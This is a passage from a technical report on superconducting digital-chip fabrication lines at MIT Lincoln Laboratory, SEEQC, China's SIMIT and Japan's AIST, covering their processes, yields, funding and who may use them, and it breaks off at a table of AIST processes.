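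Designers can avoid very large dies by dividing a system among several small chips. Lincoln Laboratory attaches chips face down to a superconducting carrier with bumps of indium, a soft metal, and has demonstrated up to 70,000 bumps on a chip. The carrier is usually 32 millimetres square, but 50 millimetres is possible. If engineers test the chips before attaching them, they can discard a defective chip instead of a whole processor. However, this approach requires extra assembly work and makes the connections between the parts longer.

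### How SFQ7ee is meant to reach 100 million junctions

In the 2017 roadmap, the SFQ7ee node was mainly a finer version of SFQ5ee. The plan now includes new materials and a target of about 100 million junctions per square centimetre, up from the 15 million demonstrated by 2023. Holmes warned in 2019 that going beyond 10 million would require significant changes.

A logic circuit needs about one inductor for every junction, and the inductors currently take up most of the space. Niobium nitride can shrink them because it has high kinetic inductance, which comes from the inertia of the paired electrons that carry a supercurrent. The nitride has fewer of these pairs than niobium, so they must move faster to carry the same current.

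Tolpygo and colleagues give formulas that show how much this could help. Take a junction with a critical current of 150 microamperes and a density of 600 µA/µm². The inductor that goes with it needs about 4.4 picohenries on average, less than a full storage loop. That takes 7.7 micrometres of niobium wire 250 nanometres wide, but only 0.35 micrometre of niobium nitride wire of the same width and 100 nanometres thick. Allowing for gaps and vias, and assuming that half the chip's area is usable, one layer can hold:

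- 12 million niobium inductors per square centimetre
- 93 million niobium nitride inductors per square centimetre
- 98 million junctions per square centimetre, without shunt resistors

Niobium inductors would leave most of the room for junctions unused. If the inductors are niobium nitride instead, the inductor and junction densities nearly match, at close to the 100 million that the laboratory wants.

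The nitride can't replace niobium everywhere. Magnetic fields penetrate it to a depth of about 490 nanometres, compared with 90 for niobium, so a thin sheet of it shields poorly. It also weakens transformers, because a shorter wire shares less of its magnetic field with its neighbour. Tolpygo and colleagues therefore deposit niobium on top of the nitride and pattern the two films separately. The wire behaves like niobium where both films remain, and the nitride forms a compact inductor where the niobium is etched away.

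The calculation also depends on self-shunted junctions, which damp themselves and so need no shunt resistor. Johnson estimates that the resistor makes each junction about ten times as large. Tolpygo and colleagues now describe niobium junctions at 600 µA/µm² as still needing one. In tests the team reported in 2019, the resistance of these junctions also varied about twice as much within a chip as that of junctions at the standard density. Niobium nitride barriers do produce self-shunted junctions, but Johnson reports that the voltage that sets their switching speed is four to five times lower than with aluminium oxide.

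In a third change, the laboratory is testing a 50-nanometre film of tantalum oxide, instead of silicon dioxide, as the insulator for the lines that carry data and clock signals. This would let designers make the lines 7 to 10 times narrower.

The inductors are the most advanced of the three main parts, and the self-shunted junctions are the least certain. AQFP circuits need no shunts, so they would benefit sooner. Johnson sees a path to about 20 million AQFP cells per square centimetre. Even 100 million junctions would make only about ten million logic gates. For comparison, Johnson cites Nvidia's GB200, an AI module whose two graphics processors have 208 billion transistors each. The target is also a quarter of the density imec has proposed.

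### Trapped magnetic flux

Trapped magnetic fields can make superconducting chips fail, a problem silicon chips don't have. A superconductor expels magnetic fields as it cools, but some of the field may remain in the film as vortices, small whirlpools of current that each hold one flux quantum. Defects in the metal pin the vortices in place. A vortex close to a junction can shift the junction's operating range or stop the circuit from working. To remove it, the operator has to warm the chip above about 9 kelvin and cool it again, and new vortices may settle elsewhere.

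The number of vortices depends on the stray magnetic field. Inside a single magnetic shield the field is typically about 1 microtesla, enough for about 50,000 vortices per square centimetre. Three layers of shielding reduce the number to about 5,000. Designers deal with the rest by cutting narrow openings, called moats, in the superconducting ground planes above and below the circuit. While the metal is still close to its transition temperature, the vortices can move into the moats, which attract them and hold their flux where it usually does no harm.

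Golden and colleagues tested the method on chips with 108,500 junctions, cooling them repeatedly in magnetic fields of up to about 1.2 microtesla. Chips with slits 0.3 micrometre wide, which covered less than 2 per cent of the circuit, worked after every cooldown. This removes one serious objection to large superconducting circuits, that protecting them from flux would take too much space.

The result holds only for a stack of two ground planes more than a micrometre apart. The chips failed after every cooldown when the team put a third sheet of niobium 200 nanometres below the lower ground plane, and also when the moats in the two planes did not line up. The team found that ground planes need to be at least about 0.6 micrometre apart. Its explanation is that vortices in neighbouring layers attract each other and line up, so they have to move together. Each extra layer adds defects that hold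 the vortices back but hardly increases the pull of the moats.

Complex circuits need a third or fourth ground plane to separate signals from power lines, and neighbouring wiring layers in SFQ5ee are only 200 nanometres apart, so designers can't use every layer freely. Shrinking the cells, as SFQ7ee is meant to do, leaves less space for moats, the openings in ground planes that trap magnetic flux, and brings the trapped flux closer to the junctions.

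Engineers can't yet predict where flux will settle in a real layout. Semenov and colleagues saw about one serious trapping event per 2,000 cells in their largest registers, but none in a 16,000-cell register cooled ten times, and could not explain the difference. To study the problem, Lincoln Laboratory has built a microscope that uses light-emitting defects in diamond to map the magnetic field above a cold chip. In early results, places where two niobium strips crossed began to hold flux at fields more than 20 times weaker than the strips themselves did, so rules worked out for simple strips may fail for circuits.

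### Who owns, funds and schedules the line

MIT runs Lincoln Laboratory for the US government as a federally funded research and development center with about 4,500 employees. The Pentagon's Under Secretary for Research and Engineering is its primary sponsor, and an Air Force office at Hanscom Air Force Base in Massachusetts administers the contract. The laboratory requires all federally sponsored work, including work for civilian agencies, to go through that contract. The Air Force awarded the latest one without competition (SAM Daily, 2025), and it runs until 31 March 2030 (ExecutiveGov).

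The niobium line shares its building and many of its tools with other chip projects. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Microsystems Prototyping Foundry* (2023), a brochure for customers, describes an 18,000-square-foot cleanroom with more than 100 process tools that runs around the clock five days a week. The brochure advertises the plant as the US government's most advanced chip foundry. The Pentagon's DMEA has accredited the plant as a trusted supplier of chip design, manufacture and packaging for defence work.

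IARPA was the line's main backer during C3. By 2023 the engineers' papers credited the Under Secretary's office instead, as do Johnson's slides of October 2025. The line's funding had moved from a fixed-term programme aimed at building a computer to general defence research money. This is consistent with the slower pace after SFQ5ee, although neither Johnson nor Holmes attributes the slowdown to a shortage of money.

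The plans for SuperTools, a second IARPA programme, show how a sponsor can control the manufacturing schedule. The programme was meant to create design software for superconducting chips, which existing silicon tools could not handle. In its call for proposals, IARPA (2016) promised to supply foundry services itself, so contractors would not need to buy time on a production line. It would also choose the benchmark circuits and set the months in which teams had to submit finished designs for manufacture. IARPA's *SuperTools* gives September 2017 as the start of the five-year programme and names Lincoln Laboratory as one of four organisations that tested the results.

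### Who may use it

Access depends mainly on having a US government sponsor. The *DoW Project Sponsor Guide* (2026) explains how defence offices start and pay for projects under the Air Force contract, and a similar guide covers other federal agencies. Companies can also work with the foundry through cooperative research agreements, small-business research programmes or test agreements, according to its web page.

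The test agreement is the closest thing to an ordinary foundry order, and the brochure offers 200-millimetre wafer processing under it. The laboratory's template, *Test Agreement*, relies on a federal law that lets defence laboratories sell certain services to outsiders. The customer pays a set fee, and the laboratory must first determine that the work will not harm its primary mission. According to the accompanying web page, *Test Agreements*, the laboratory does no research or development under such a contract, and the customer owns the test data. An outside customer can therefore have a chip made or tested, but government work comes first, and the customer can't pay for changes to the process.

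Foreign researchers have used the line nonetheless. Johnson's examples include an AQFP gate that a group at Yokohama National University in Japan laid out for SFQ5ee, and a test circuit credited jointly to Yokohama and the American company Hypres. The laboratory also used SFQ5ee to make microwave filters designed by the University of Waterloo in Canada, but these contain no Josephson junctions, so they show access only to the wiring layers. Yokohama also has another supplier, AIST in Japan, which made the AQFP multiplier that the university demonstrated in 2025.

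Johnson does not say under which agreements these foreign groups obtained their chips. The clearest written conditions are in the SuperTools call, which allowed foreign organisations and individuals to take part if they complied with non-disclosure agreements, security regulations and US export law. The lead contractor also had to ensure that their work did not compromise US security interests. These conditions applied only to that programme, and a foreign group without an American partner or sponsor had no comparable published route. Johnson reports that more than 700 publications refer to SFQ5ee, but this overstates the number of users because researchers can design or simulate a circuit for a process without having it made.

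Access to the laboratory's qubit fabrication is more open, though only within the United States. The SQUILL Foundry makes qubit chips for researchers on US government-funded projects. The Laboratory for Physical Sciences, a government research centre in Maryland, started it on a small scale in 2021 and expanded it in 2023. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *SQUILL Foundry* reports that the foundry has served more than 30 research groups and delivered over 400 devices. One wafer can carry up to 110 designs, with six copies of each.

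The laboratory also can't act as a general merchant foundry, because under its test agreements it may not compete directly with American companies that offer the same service. This rule had little effect on the niobium line as long as no company could match SFQ5ee. If an American company offered a comparable process, the laboratory might have to send paying customers to that company.

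## SEEQC's commercial foundry in New York and its planned line in Taiwan

SEEQC, an American company, makes superconducting chips for paying customers at the foundry in Elmsford, New York, that Hypres once ran. Its own products are control chips for quantum computers, and it has developed a special process for them.

### From Hypres to SEEQC

SEEQC began in 2019, when Hypres transferred assets to it, according to Stock Analysis' *SeeQC, Inc. (SEQC)*. Those assets included the Elmsford foundry. What Hypres kept is less clear, but it evidently continued as a company for a time, since the investor database Kando lists SEEQC's address as care of Hypres.

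Venture capital funds financed the new company. According to Quantum Computing Report, BlueYard Capital is a main shareholder and led a $6.8 million round at the time of the split. Kando lists M Ventures, Merck's investment arm, as another early backer. EQT Ventures led a later $22.4 million round, in which FAM AB also invested. The Taiwanese electronics manufacturer Kinpo Group has since bought shares.

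SEEQC tried two routes to the stock market in 2026. In January it announced a merger with Allegro Merger Corp., a company already registered with the US securities regulator. The deal valued the combined business at about $1 billion and included a private share sale of about $65 million. In June SEEQC also filed for an ordinary share offering on Nasdaq.

The merger agreement then ended, according to Quartr's *SeeQC (SEQC) investor relations material*, an automated summary of the company's latest registration filing. SEEQC no longer expects the money from the private sale, and if it completes the offering, it may have to give Allegro up to $2 million in cash and $6 million in shares. The filing includes accounts to 30 September 2026 and describes the offering as still to come, so neither the merger nor the offering had changed the company's ownership by then.

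### A process for chips that sit beside qubits

The qubits in a superconducting quantum computer work at about 20 millikelvin, far colder than the 4 kelvin at which ordinary niobium logic runs. Most of these computers control their qubits with racks of room-temperature electronics and bulky wiring. SEEQC wants to replace much of this equipment with SFQ chips mounted against the qubit chip. A refrigerator can remove very little heat at 20 millikelvin, so these chips must use much less energy than SFQ chips usually do.

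*High Density Fabrication Process for Single Flux Quantum Circuits* (Yohannes, Renzullo et al., 2023) describes the process that SEEQC developed for this purpose. Its smallest junctions have a critical current of 10 microamperes, about a tenth of the usual value at 4 kelvin. The energy of each switching event falls in proportion, to about 2×10⁻²⁰ joule. Thermal noise would cause errors at such low currents in a 4-kelvin circuit, but it is much weaker at 20 millikelvin.

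The process has a critical current density of 10 µA/µm², so a 10-microampere junction has an area of one square micrometre. It uses 150-millimetre wafers, compared with 200-millimetre wafers for Lincoln Laboratory's SFQ5ee, and has five superconducting layers rather than eight. Its smallest junctions are about 1.1 micrometres across, compared with 0.7 for SFQ5ee.

Lower currents need larger inductors, because a storage loop's inductance multiplied by its junction's critical current has to reach about one flux quantum. For SEEQC's smallest junctions, that means about ten times the usual inductance:

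10 µA junction: 2.07×10⁻¹⁵ Wb ÷ 10 µA ≈ 207 pH

The inductance of a thin-film strip depends on the ratio of its length to its width, so engineers state it per square. A niobium wire between two ground planes has about 0.4 pH per square. An inductor of 207 pH therefore needs about 520 squares, or roughly half a millimetre of wire one micrometre wide. SEEQC's process adds a 40-nanometre film of niobium nitride with 8.5 pH per square, which reduces the length to about 24 micrometres. Lincoln Laboratory's process had already produced the first successful SFQ circuit with a high-inductance film, an 8-bit arithmetic unit with large inductors of molybdenum nitride.

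The whole circuit shrinks much less than its inductors do, because the junctions, resistors and contacts still take up space. When Yohannes and colleagues built nearly the same test circuit with and without the nitride, the version without it was about 2.5 times as large.

The shunt resistors also need about ten times the resistance. SEEQC makes them from an alloy of palladium and gold because molybdenum, the usual metal, becomes a superconductor below about 0.9 kelvin.

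SEEQC puts the qubits and the control logic on separate chips, so it doesn't have to make both in one process. Metal bumps 5 or 10 micrometres tall hold the two chips face to face. Each bump has a hard core of aluminium or copper, which sets the gap, and a soft indium cap, which sticks to the other chip. A niobium sheet shields most of the control chip. Where the control chip has to interact with the qubits, the foundry etches away the exposed insulator, which would otherwise absorb the qubits' energy.

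Yohannes and colleagues found that the critical current density had a standard deviation of less than 3 per cent across a wafer. The nitride film was less uniform. On 34 wafers that SEEQC made over two years, its average inductance was usually within 10 per cent of the target, with a standard deviation of up to 8 per cent across each wafer.

The most complex circuit on the foundry's standard test chip, a switch with a memory cell, had only 119 junctions. It worked with almost no errors as long as its supply current stayed within 12 per cent of the middle of its working range. The team ran it 100 times at each setting, too few to detect an error rate well below 1 per cent. But the team tested it at 4.2 kelvin, where noise disturbs the circuit more than at 20 millikelvin.

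These results are good evidence that the process is stable for small control circuits, but we can't infer much from them about whether the line could make a processor with 100,000 junctions. The control method has also worked on qubits, with operations more than 99.9 per cent accurate at nanowatt power levels, according to Quantum Computing Report.

### What the foundry sells

The foundry also makes chips for governments, companies and universities around the world. Customers can share a multi-project wafer or pay for a whole one. SEEQC's *Foundry Services* lists four, five, six or eight superconducting layers and critical current densities of 1, 10, 45 or 100 µA/µm². A chip with four niobium layers typically takes six weeks, and one with six layers takes eight weeks. The foundry also makes magnetic sensors, single-photon detectors and carriers that connect several chips. SEEQC will design,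 test and package customers' chips on request.

The top of this range, eight layers and 100 µA/µm², matches the standard figures for Lincoln Laboratory's SFQ5ee process. But the list omits the smallest junction, the narrowest wire and the defect rate, which largely determine how big a circuit the foundry could make successfully. A customer might therefore be able to move a small design from Lincoln Laboratory to Elmsford after adapting it to different design rules, but the published figures don't show whether a large one would work.

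The Elmsford foundry is small. Mid-Hudson News reports that it shares 12,000 square feet with a product development and testing centre, which SEEQC finished renovating in 2022. Lincoln Laboratory's cleanroom alone covers 18,000 square feet. The foundry has made more than 5,000 chip designs under Hypres and SEEQC, but this number is a poor guide to capacity because one wafer can carry many designs.

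SEEQC advertises high-volume production without giving a figure. The 34 wafers in the nitride study average fewer than 1.5 a month. The plant also runs other processes, so its total output may be much higher. For comparison, the petaflops computer in the NSA's 2005 assessment would have required a foundry to start 240 wafers a month.

### The planned line in Taiwan

In December 2025 SEEQC announced a second production line with Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), which helped to establish the island's chip industry. According to SEEQC (2025), the partners expect the line to lower costs and give customers a second source of supply. Because they will build it specifically for SEEQC's own SFQ control chips, it would not be another foundry where outsiders could have their own designs made.

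The first phase consists of technology transfer and process development, with SEEQC's engineers advising throughout construction. The finished chips will go to SEEQC's headquarters in Elmsford, where the company will combine them with qubits and test them.

In January 2026 SEEQC said it would keep its core quantum architecture and intellectual property in the United States. But ITRI can't make the chips in Taiwan without knowing how to produce the junctions and wiring, and US export law may require a licence to transfer that knowledge. SEEQC would keep control of the chip designs and final assembly, so ITRI could not supply complete control systems by itself. SEEQC would still depend on ITRI for any chips it could not make in Elmsford.

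The January announcement described ITRI's production work as still to come. Neither announcement gives an opening date, a wafer size or a planned output, or identifies who will own the equipment. The line therefore can't yet count as manufacturing capacity.

SEEQC has other partners in Taiwan. Kinpo is helping to develop the room-temperature electronics that go with the control chips. National Taiwan University is working with the University of California, Berkeley, on silicon circuits that connect to SFQ processors. Their work includes a joint design to be made at TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker.

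### The NORDTECH project

In June 2026 SEEQC announced its part in a four-year project at the Northeast Regional Defense Technology Hub (NORDTECH), one of eight regional centres in the Pentagon-backed Microelectronics Commons programme. The project aims to make superconducting qubits on 300-millimetre wafers, using tantalum and tantalum nitride. SEEQC is a subcontractor to NY Creates, a chip research organisation in Albany, New York. The other partners include Cornell and Princeton universities, D-Wave and the Air Force Research Laboratory.

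SEEQC (2026) describes its job as testing and design. It will develop a system to test many qubits at low temperature and will report the results to the teams making the qubits. It will also prepare a process design kit, a set of files that lets commercial design software lay out chips for a particular production line.

None of this adds capacity for niobium logic, and SEEQC's own plant handles only 150-millimetre wafers. The project could still bring SEEQC business, because the company is also helping to make the qubit designs compatible with its control chips.

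### How far SEEQC depends on government money

Hypres relied heavily on defence contracts, and SEEQC has also received public support. Inknowvation's *Company Profile* lists awards from the US government's small-business research programme between 2019 and 2022. For the Elmsford expansion, a regional development council recommended a $600,000 state grant, and New York's public power authority provided cheap electricity. In return, SEEQC agreed to create 29 jobs and keep nine. The company also works with Britain's National Quantum Computing Centre and supports IBM in a DARPA quantum computing programme.

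Even so, private investors cover most of the company's costs. The table gives the figures from Quartr's summary.

| Period | Revenue ($ million) | Net loss ($ million) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2024 | 0.8 | 10.1 |
| 2025 | 4.2 | 12.2 |
| January–September 2025 | 2.3 | 8.8 |
| January–September 2026 | 2.8 | 14.3 |

Quartr's summary doesn't separate government customers from private ones. But revenue covered only about a quarter of SEEQC's costs in 2025, so investors' money had to cover the rest even if all of that revenue came from governments.

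Outside foundry orders appear to contribute very little to SEEQC's revenue. In 2025, about 95 per cent of revenue came from engineering and integration work related to quantum computing, and the other 5 per cent, roughly $210,000, came from sales of fully commercial products. SEEQC classes wafer fabrication as commercial, so foundry orders probably fall within the 5 per cent. If so, they could not support the plant without SEEQC's quantum business.

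SEEQC therefore depends less on government than Lincoln Laboratory does, but it needs investors to keep funding its losses. Its cash fell by $13 million in the first nine months of 2026, leaving $15 million, enough for about ten months at the same rate. Management reported substantial doubt about whether the company could keep operating for another year. A successful share offering would give it more time, but otherwise it would need another source of money to keep the foundry open.

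## The niobium processes of Shanghai's SIMIT, 2020 to 2026

China's main production line for superconducting digital chips belongs to the Shanghai Institute of Microsystem and Information Technology (SIMIT), a state research institute. Between 2020 and 2023, SIMIT increased the number of niobium layers in its processes from three to seven, one fewer than in Lincoln Laboratory's SFQ5ee. But the circuits it has described in detail are far smaller than Lincoln Laboratory's, and it has published very little about yield.

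### The institute and the superconducting computer programme

SIMIT is part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It grew out of an engineering institute founded in 1928 and developed China's first 8-bit and 16-bit microprocessors, according to the academy's *Shanghai Institute of Microsystem and Information Technology*. It has also built satellites and supplied chips for the Beidou navigation system. The academy credits it with an acceleration sensor for "strategic equipment" that weakened a foreign embargo, so SIMIT has experience replacing parts that China couldn't buy. Its Center for Excellence in Superconducting Electronics makes chips in a cleanroom called the Superconducting Electronics Facility.

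In November 2017 the academy launched a programme to build a superconducting computer, mainly to reduce the energy use of supercomputers. The South China Morning Post's *Can China build a US$145 million superconducting computer* reported in 2018 that the budget was up to 1 billion yuan and that the academy hoped for a prototype as early as 2022. The newspaper also wrote of processors running at 770 GHz, but that figure matches a 1999 record for a single flip-flop, one of the simplest SFQ circuits, and does not show how fast a processor could run.

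Zheng Dongning, a physicist at the Institute of Physics in Beijing, thought 2022 was "a bit of a rush" and warned that some technical problems could take years to solve however much China spent. He appears to have been right. In July 2022 a review led by SIMIT, *Superconducting single flux quantum (SFQ) technology for power-efficiency computing* (Ren, Tang and colleagues, 2022), described China's achievement as a set of basic software and hardware platforms for designing large circuits, and still placed the United States and Japan at the cutting edge. SIMIT's engineers have since described chips that could be parts of a computer, but not a complete one.

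SIMIT's papers on its two processes credit the same grant from the academy's Strategic Priority Research Program. The grant was probably for the superconducting computer, though the papers don't name the project. The Shanghai city government also supported both processes, and by 2023 the National Natural Science Foundation and a national research programme were contributing too. A SIMIT chip described in 2026 had support only from the foundation and a state laboratory for chip materials, which suggests that the academy's large grant had ended, at least for this kind of work. *钇钡铜氧薄膜与约瑟夫森结研究进展* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) credits another of the academy's superconductivity programmes for research on high-temperature superconductors, but it isn't clear whether SIMIT receives any of that money.

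### The three-layer process

Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2020) described SIMIT's first standard process, later named Nb03, in *Development of Multi-Layer Fabrication Process for SFQ Large Scale Integrated Digital Circuits*. The process uses ten masks to make three niobium layers and one layer of molybdenum resistors on a 100-millimetre wafer. Its junctions have a critical current density of 6 kA/cm², and the smallest are 1.4 micrometres across.

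SIMIT makes the resistors first, then the junctions, then the wiring and a ground plane, whereas Lincoln Laboratory puts five niobium layers under its junctions. SIMIT's junctions therefore lie close to the wafer's smooth surface, and Nb03 needs no planarization. Ying and colleagues expected this order to make the junctions more uniform and to protect them from stress in the films. The drawback is that nearly all the wiring has to go above the junctions.

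After etching the upper niobium, SIMIT had to remove the aluminium and its oxide from around each junction. Many foundries do this with an ion beam, but this can redeposit metal on the side of the junction, letting current leak past the barrier. SIMIT instead dissolved the material with photoresist developer, which its automated coating machines already used. This was more repeatable than etching by hand.

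The published test circuits were small. An AND gate worked at low frequency with its supply current anywhere from 35 per cent below to 40 per cent above the design value.

### Nb04 and its seven layers

Ying, Zhang and colleagues presented the next process, Nb04, in *Development of 15kA/cm² Fabrication Process for Superconducting Integrated Digital Circuits* (2023). It has seven niobium layers and needs 19 masks. The junctions are still at the bottom. Above them are a wiring layer, two layers of transmission lines between a pair of ground planes, and a power layer at the top. Large circuits need the transmission lines to carry pulses between distant gates without junctions along the way.

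Unlike Nb03, this process needs planarization. Polishing removes material unevenly where some areas have much more metal than others, so the engineers fill the empty areas with unused metal shapes. They also stopped using the developer, which sometimes left black residue. The line now protects each junction with 10 nanometres of silicon dioxide and then uses an ion beam after all.

The critical current density rose to 15 kA/cm², which should make the junctions about 1.6 times as fast as those in Nb03. The higher density also makes the barrier harder to control. In thick barriers with a low current density, if the oxygen exposure (pressure multiplied by time) is 10 per cent too low, the density rises by about 5 per cent. Ying and colleagues' measurements imply that the same error raises it by about 17 per cent in the range that SIMIT uses.

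The smallest junctions are 0.5 micrometre across, so an error of 50 nanometres in diameter changes their area, and therefore their critical current, by about 20 per cent. The same error changes the area and critical current of a 0.7-micrometre junction by about 15 per cent.

The team again tested small circuits at low frequency. Most of the gates worked with supply currents up to 40 per cent above or below the design value, about the same range as in Nb03, so the extra layers did not obviously harm the gates. But a gate has only about a dozen junctions, so these tests can't show whether the line could make a large chip without a fatal defect.

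### Neural-network chips

SIMIT's engineers have since worked on chips for spiking neural networks, in which artificial neurons communicate by pulses. The method suits SFQ circuits because they already compute with pulses. *SUSHI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes what its designers believed was the first complete neural network to run on a superconducting chip. SIMIT's process engineers worked on the chip with designers from another institution. The published performance figures are for a design with about 100,000 junctions, but the chip the team made may have had far fewer.

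*Programmable superconducting neuron with dual-timescale plasticity for ultra-efficient neuromorphic computing* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) describes a later chip in more detail. Each neuron has a superconducting loop, and every incoming pulse adds to the current in it. A resistor lets the current leak away within tens of picoseconds. If enough pulses arrive before that happens, a junction switches and the neuron sends out a pulse. Synapses, the connections between neurons, set a signal's strength by repeating each pulse a chosen number of times.

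The chip has 16 synapses and four neurons, which use 1,050 junctions. Another 2,474 junctions generate fast test signals and count the results. The network correctly classified simple four-pixel images and a standard set of flower measurements, and its synapses worked at up to about 45 GHz. The synapses could produce 20 strengths, but only the lowest six were steady enough to meet the team's standard.

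The more impressive results in the paper are projections. The 97.48 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits comes from a computer model of a much larger network. The claimed energy efficiency, at least 144 times that of silicon, is for a planned core with 1,024 synapses and about 67,500 junctions, and it excludes refrigeration. If refrigeration takes 300 watts for every watt the chip uses, the core would perform 311 billion synaptic operations per second per watt. Tianjic, the most efficient silicon chip in the comparison, performs 474 billion with its cooling included. Wang and colleagues call the factor of 300 exaggerated, but it is below Tolpygo's lowest estimate, 352. Wang's team expects a more efficient form of SFQ logic to restore a 19-fold advantage, but has not built the core with it.

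Controlling the larger core would also be difficult. External currents set the strength of each synapse and the threshold of each neuron, so the chip needs no memory for them. Each synapse needs three adjustable currents and each neuron needs two. The existing network therefore needs 56, which is within the 116 channels of the team's probe, but the planned core would need more than 3,000. Wang and colleagues suggest generating the currents on the chip or selecting the synapses in turn through shared wires, which would add circuitry.

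SIMIT made the 2026 chip in Nb03P, a version of the older three-layer process, although it had published the seven-layer Nb04 process three years earlier. The team may not have needed more layers, but no published SIMIT circuit larger than a few gates is known to use all seven.

### Comparison with SFQ5ee

The table compares the two Shanghai processes with the standard SFQ5ee figures from MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2020). The dates are those of the first papers because SIMIT has not said when each process became ready for use.

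| Measure | Nb03 (2020) | Nb04 (2023) | SFQ5ee (2015) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Niobium layers | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Critical current density (kA/cm²) | 6 | 15 | 10 |
| Smallest junction (nm) | 1,400 | 500 | 700 |
| Narrowest wire above the junctions, or in any layer for SFQ5ee (nm) | 2,000 | 1,000 | 350 |
| Wafer diameter (mm) | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Nb04 is ahead on critical current density and junction size, at least in its design figures. It has seven layers, one fewer than the Lincoln Laboratory processes that Tolpygo and colleagues described eight years before it arrived. SIMIT took about two and a half years to go from three layers to seven, while Lincoln Laboratory, with IARPA funding, went from four to eight in about one year. At SIMIT's pace an eighth layer would not take long, so the number of layers is probably not its main problem.

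The wires are further behind. Lincoln Laboratory was making wires 500 nanometres wide in 2013, and the narrowest wires in Nb04 were still twice that width ten years later. Wires take up most of the space in an SFQ circuit, so smaller junctions do little to make up for the wider wires.

The largest gap is in working circuits. Lincoln Laboratory's 2017 shift register had about 230 times as many junctions as SIMIT's 2026 chip. The synapse spacing on that chip implies a demonstrated density of roughly 65,000 junctions per square centimetre, a twentieth of what Lincoln Laboratory had reached by 2016. This comparison is somewhat unfair to SIMIT, because a shift register is much easier to pack tightly than a neural network and the SIMIT team was not trying to set a record. A large shift register made in Nb04 would give a better measure of the gap, but SIMIT has not published one.

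### Tools and know-how

SIMIT needed at least some foreign equipment. The Nb04 process prints its patterns with a Japanese machine, the Canon FPA-3000 EX4, which uses 248-nanometre light. SIMIT also measured its films with American instruments from Frontier Semiconductor and Quantum Design. The papers don't name the makers of the sputtering, etching and polishing machines, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the line China could replace with its own equipment.

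None of the named tools is especially advanced. Silicon factories were using 248-nanometre light in the 1990s, and Lincoln Laboratory uses the same wavelength to make much narrower wires (Tolpygo, Bolkhovsky and colleagues, *MIT LL Superconductor Electronics Fabrication Processes for VLSI circuits*, 2023). SIMIT could therefore probably narrow its wires without a newer type of lithography machine, by improving its etching and how it fills the gaps between wires.

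The institute has also built its own design tools: a library of standard logic cells and a circuit simulator, JSICsim, which it used for the 2026 chip. Some of its expertise came from earlier work elsewhere. Masaaki Maezawa, a co-author of the 2020 process paper, had published a library of SFQ cells for a 10 kA/cm² niobium process in 2007.

SIMIT is also working on other junction materials. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2023) made niobium nitride junctions as small as 0.09 square micrometres, about half the area of the smallest junctions in Nb04. They grew the junctions on magnesium oxide crystals, so the method would need changes before SIMIT could use it on silicon wafers.

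### Yield and volume

SIMIT has not published the figures needed to work out how many large chips it could supply. Its process papers don't include the defect density, the share of working chips, the variation in critical current across a wafer, or the number of wafers the line makes. Wang and colleagues describe the yield of current processes as high for circuits of moderate size but give no number.

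The 2026 chip provides some evidence on uniformity. Wang and colleagues took 2,352 readings from each of the 16 synapses and compared them with those from one reference synapse. Their measure is 0 when two sets of readings have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap at all. The main text reports a score below 0.15 for every synapse, but the scores in the supplement imply an average of about 0.15 and a maximum of 0.23. The synapses were fairly similar, but less so than the main text suggests. They were all within 1.4 millimetres of each other, so the result can't show how much chips from different parts of a wafer vary.

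The nearest thing to a yield figure is for magnetic sensors used in brain scans. *应用于超导脑磁系统的集成超导量子干涉器件芯片的设计与性能评估* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 80 per cent of the 171 sensors tested, which had junctions 0.7 micrometre wide, met the target for low noise. Such sensors usually have only two junctions each, so this is weak evidence about the yield of logic chips with thousands.

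In 2018 the South China Morning Post repeated an academy statement that Chinese researchers had achieved mass production of chips with 10,000 junctions in 2017. For half of such chips to work, no more than about seven junctions in 100,000 could be faulty. A million-junction chip would need a defect rate a hundred times lower, so the statement is plausible. However, the newspaper gave no output or defect rate, and "mass production" could simply mean that one wafer carried many copies of the chip.

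SIMIT may have gained some capacity since then. The Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality says in its report for 2025 that SIMIT has completed a line for 4-inch and 6-inch wafers. A 6-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 4-inch one. The 2026 chip was still made on a 4-inch wafer. None of SIMIT's papers describes terms on which outsiders could order chips.

### Other Chinese lines

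The Shanghai commission calls SIMIT's line the only one in China for large-scale superconducting circuits. Several other institutions do research in the field. *中国超导电子学研究及应用进展*, a national review by Li, Wang and colleagues, has contributors from Nanjing University, the National Institute of Metrology and the Purple Mountain Observatory, among others. These institutions' laboratories could provide trained staff and perhaps some equipment for a second line.

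Origin Quantum has what Global Times calls China's first production line for quantum chips. It supplied the superconducting quantum computer Origin Wukong. Like other qubit lines, Origin's would need major changes before it could make digital logic, so it is not a ready substitute for SIMIT's.

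## Japan's AIST line and its opening to outside users in 2024

The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research institute, runs Japan's main fabrication line for superconducting digital chips in its cleanroom in Tsukuba. The line uses smaller wafers and wider wires than Lincoln Laboratory's, but Japanese universities have used the line to make some of the largest working superconducting processors. In October 2024, AIST began taking orders from outside researchers, including foreign ones.

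### From CRAVITY to Qufab

AIST opened the cleanroom in 2012 under the name CRAVITY. Mutsuo Hidaka and Shuichi Nagasawa came to AIST from ISTEC, the earlier Japanese foundry, and before that had worked at the electronics company NEC. Their 2021 review of the cleanroom's work, *Fabrication Process for Superconducting Digital Circuits*, concluded that more advanced circuits would require new machines and a better cleanroom.

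AIST upgraded the facility in 2022 and renamed it Qufab, short for Superconducting Quantum Circuit Fabrication Facility. AIST replaced 27 machines and moved from 3-inch to 4-inch wafers, which have about 1.8 times the area, as Fumihiro China, Nagasawa and colleagues (2024) report in *Superconducting digital circuits fabrication process at AIST*. The cleanroom covers 720 square metres, less than half the area of Lincoln Laboratory's.

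### The digital processes

The 2021 review describes three processes for digital circuits.

| Process | Niobium layers | Critical current density (kA/cm²) | Smallest junction (µm) | Narrowest wire (µm) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| STP2 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 × 2 | 1.5 |
| HSTP | 4 | 10 | 1 × 1 | 1.0 |
| ADP2 | 9 | 10 | 1 × 1 | 1.0 |

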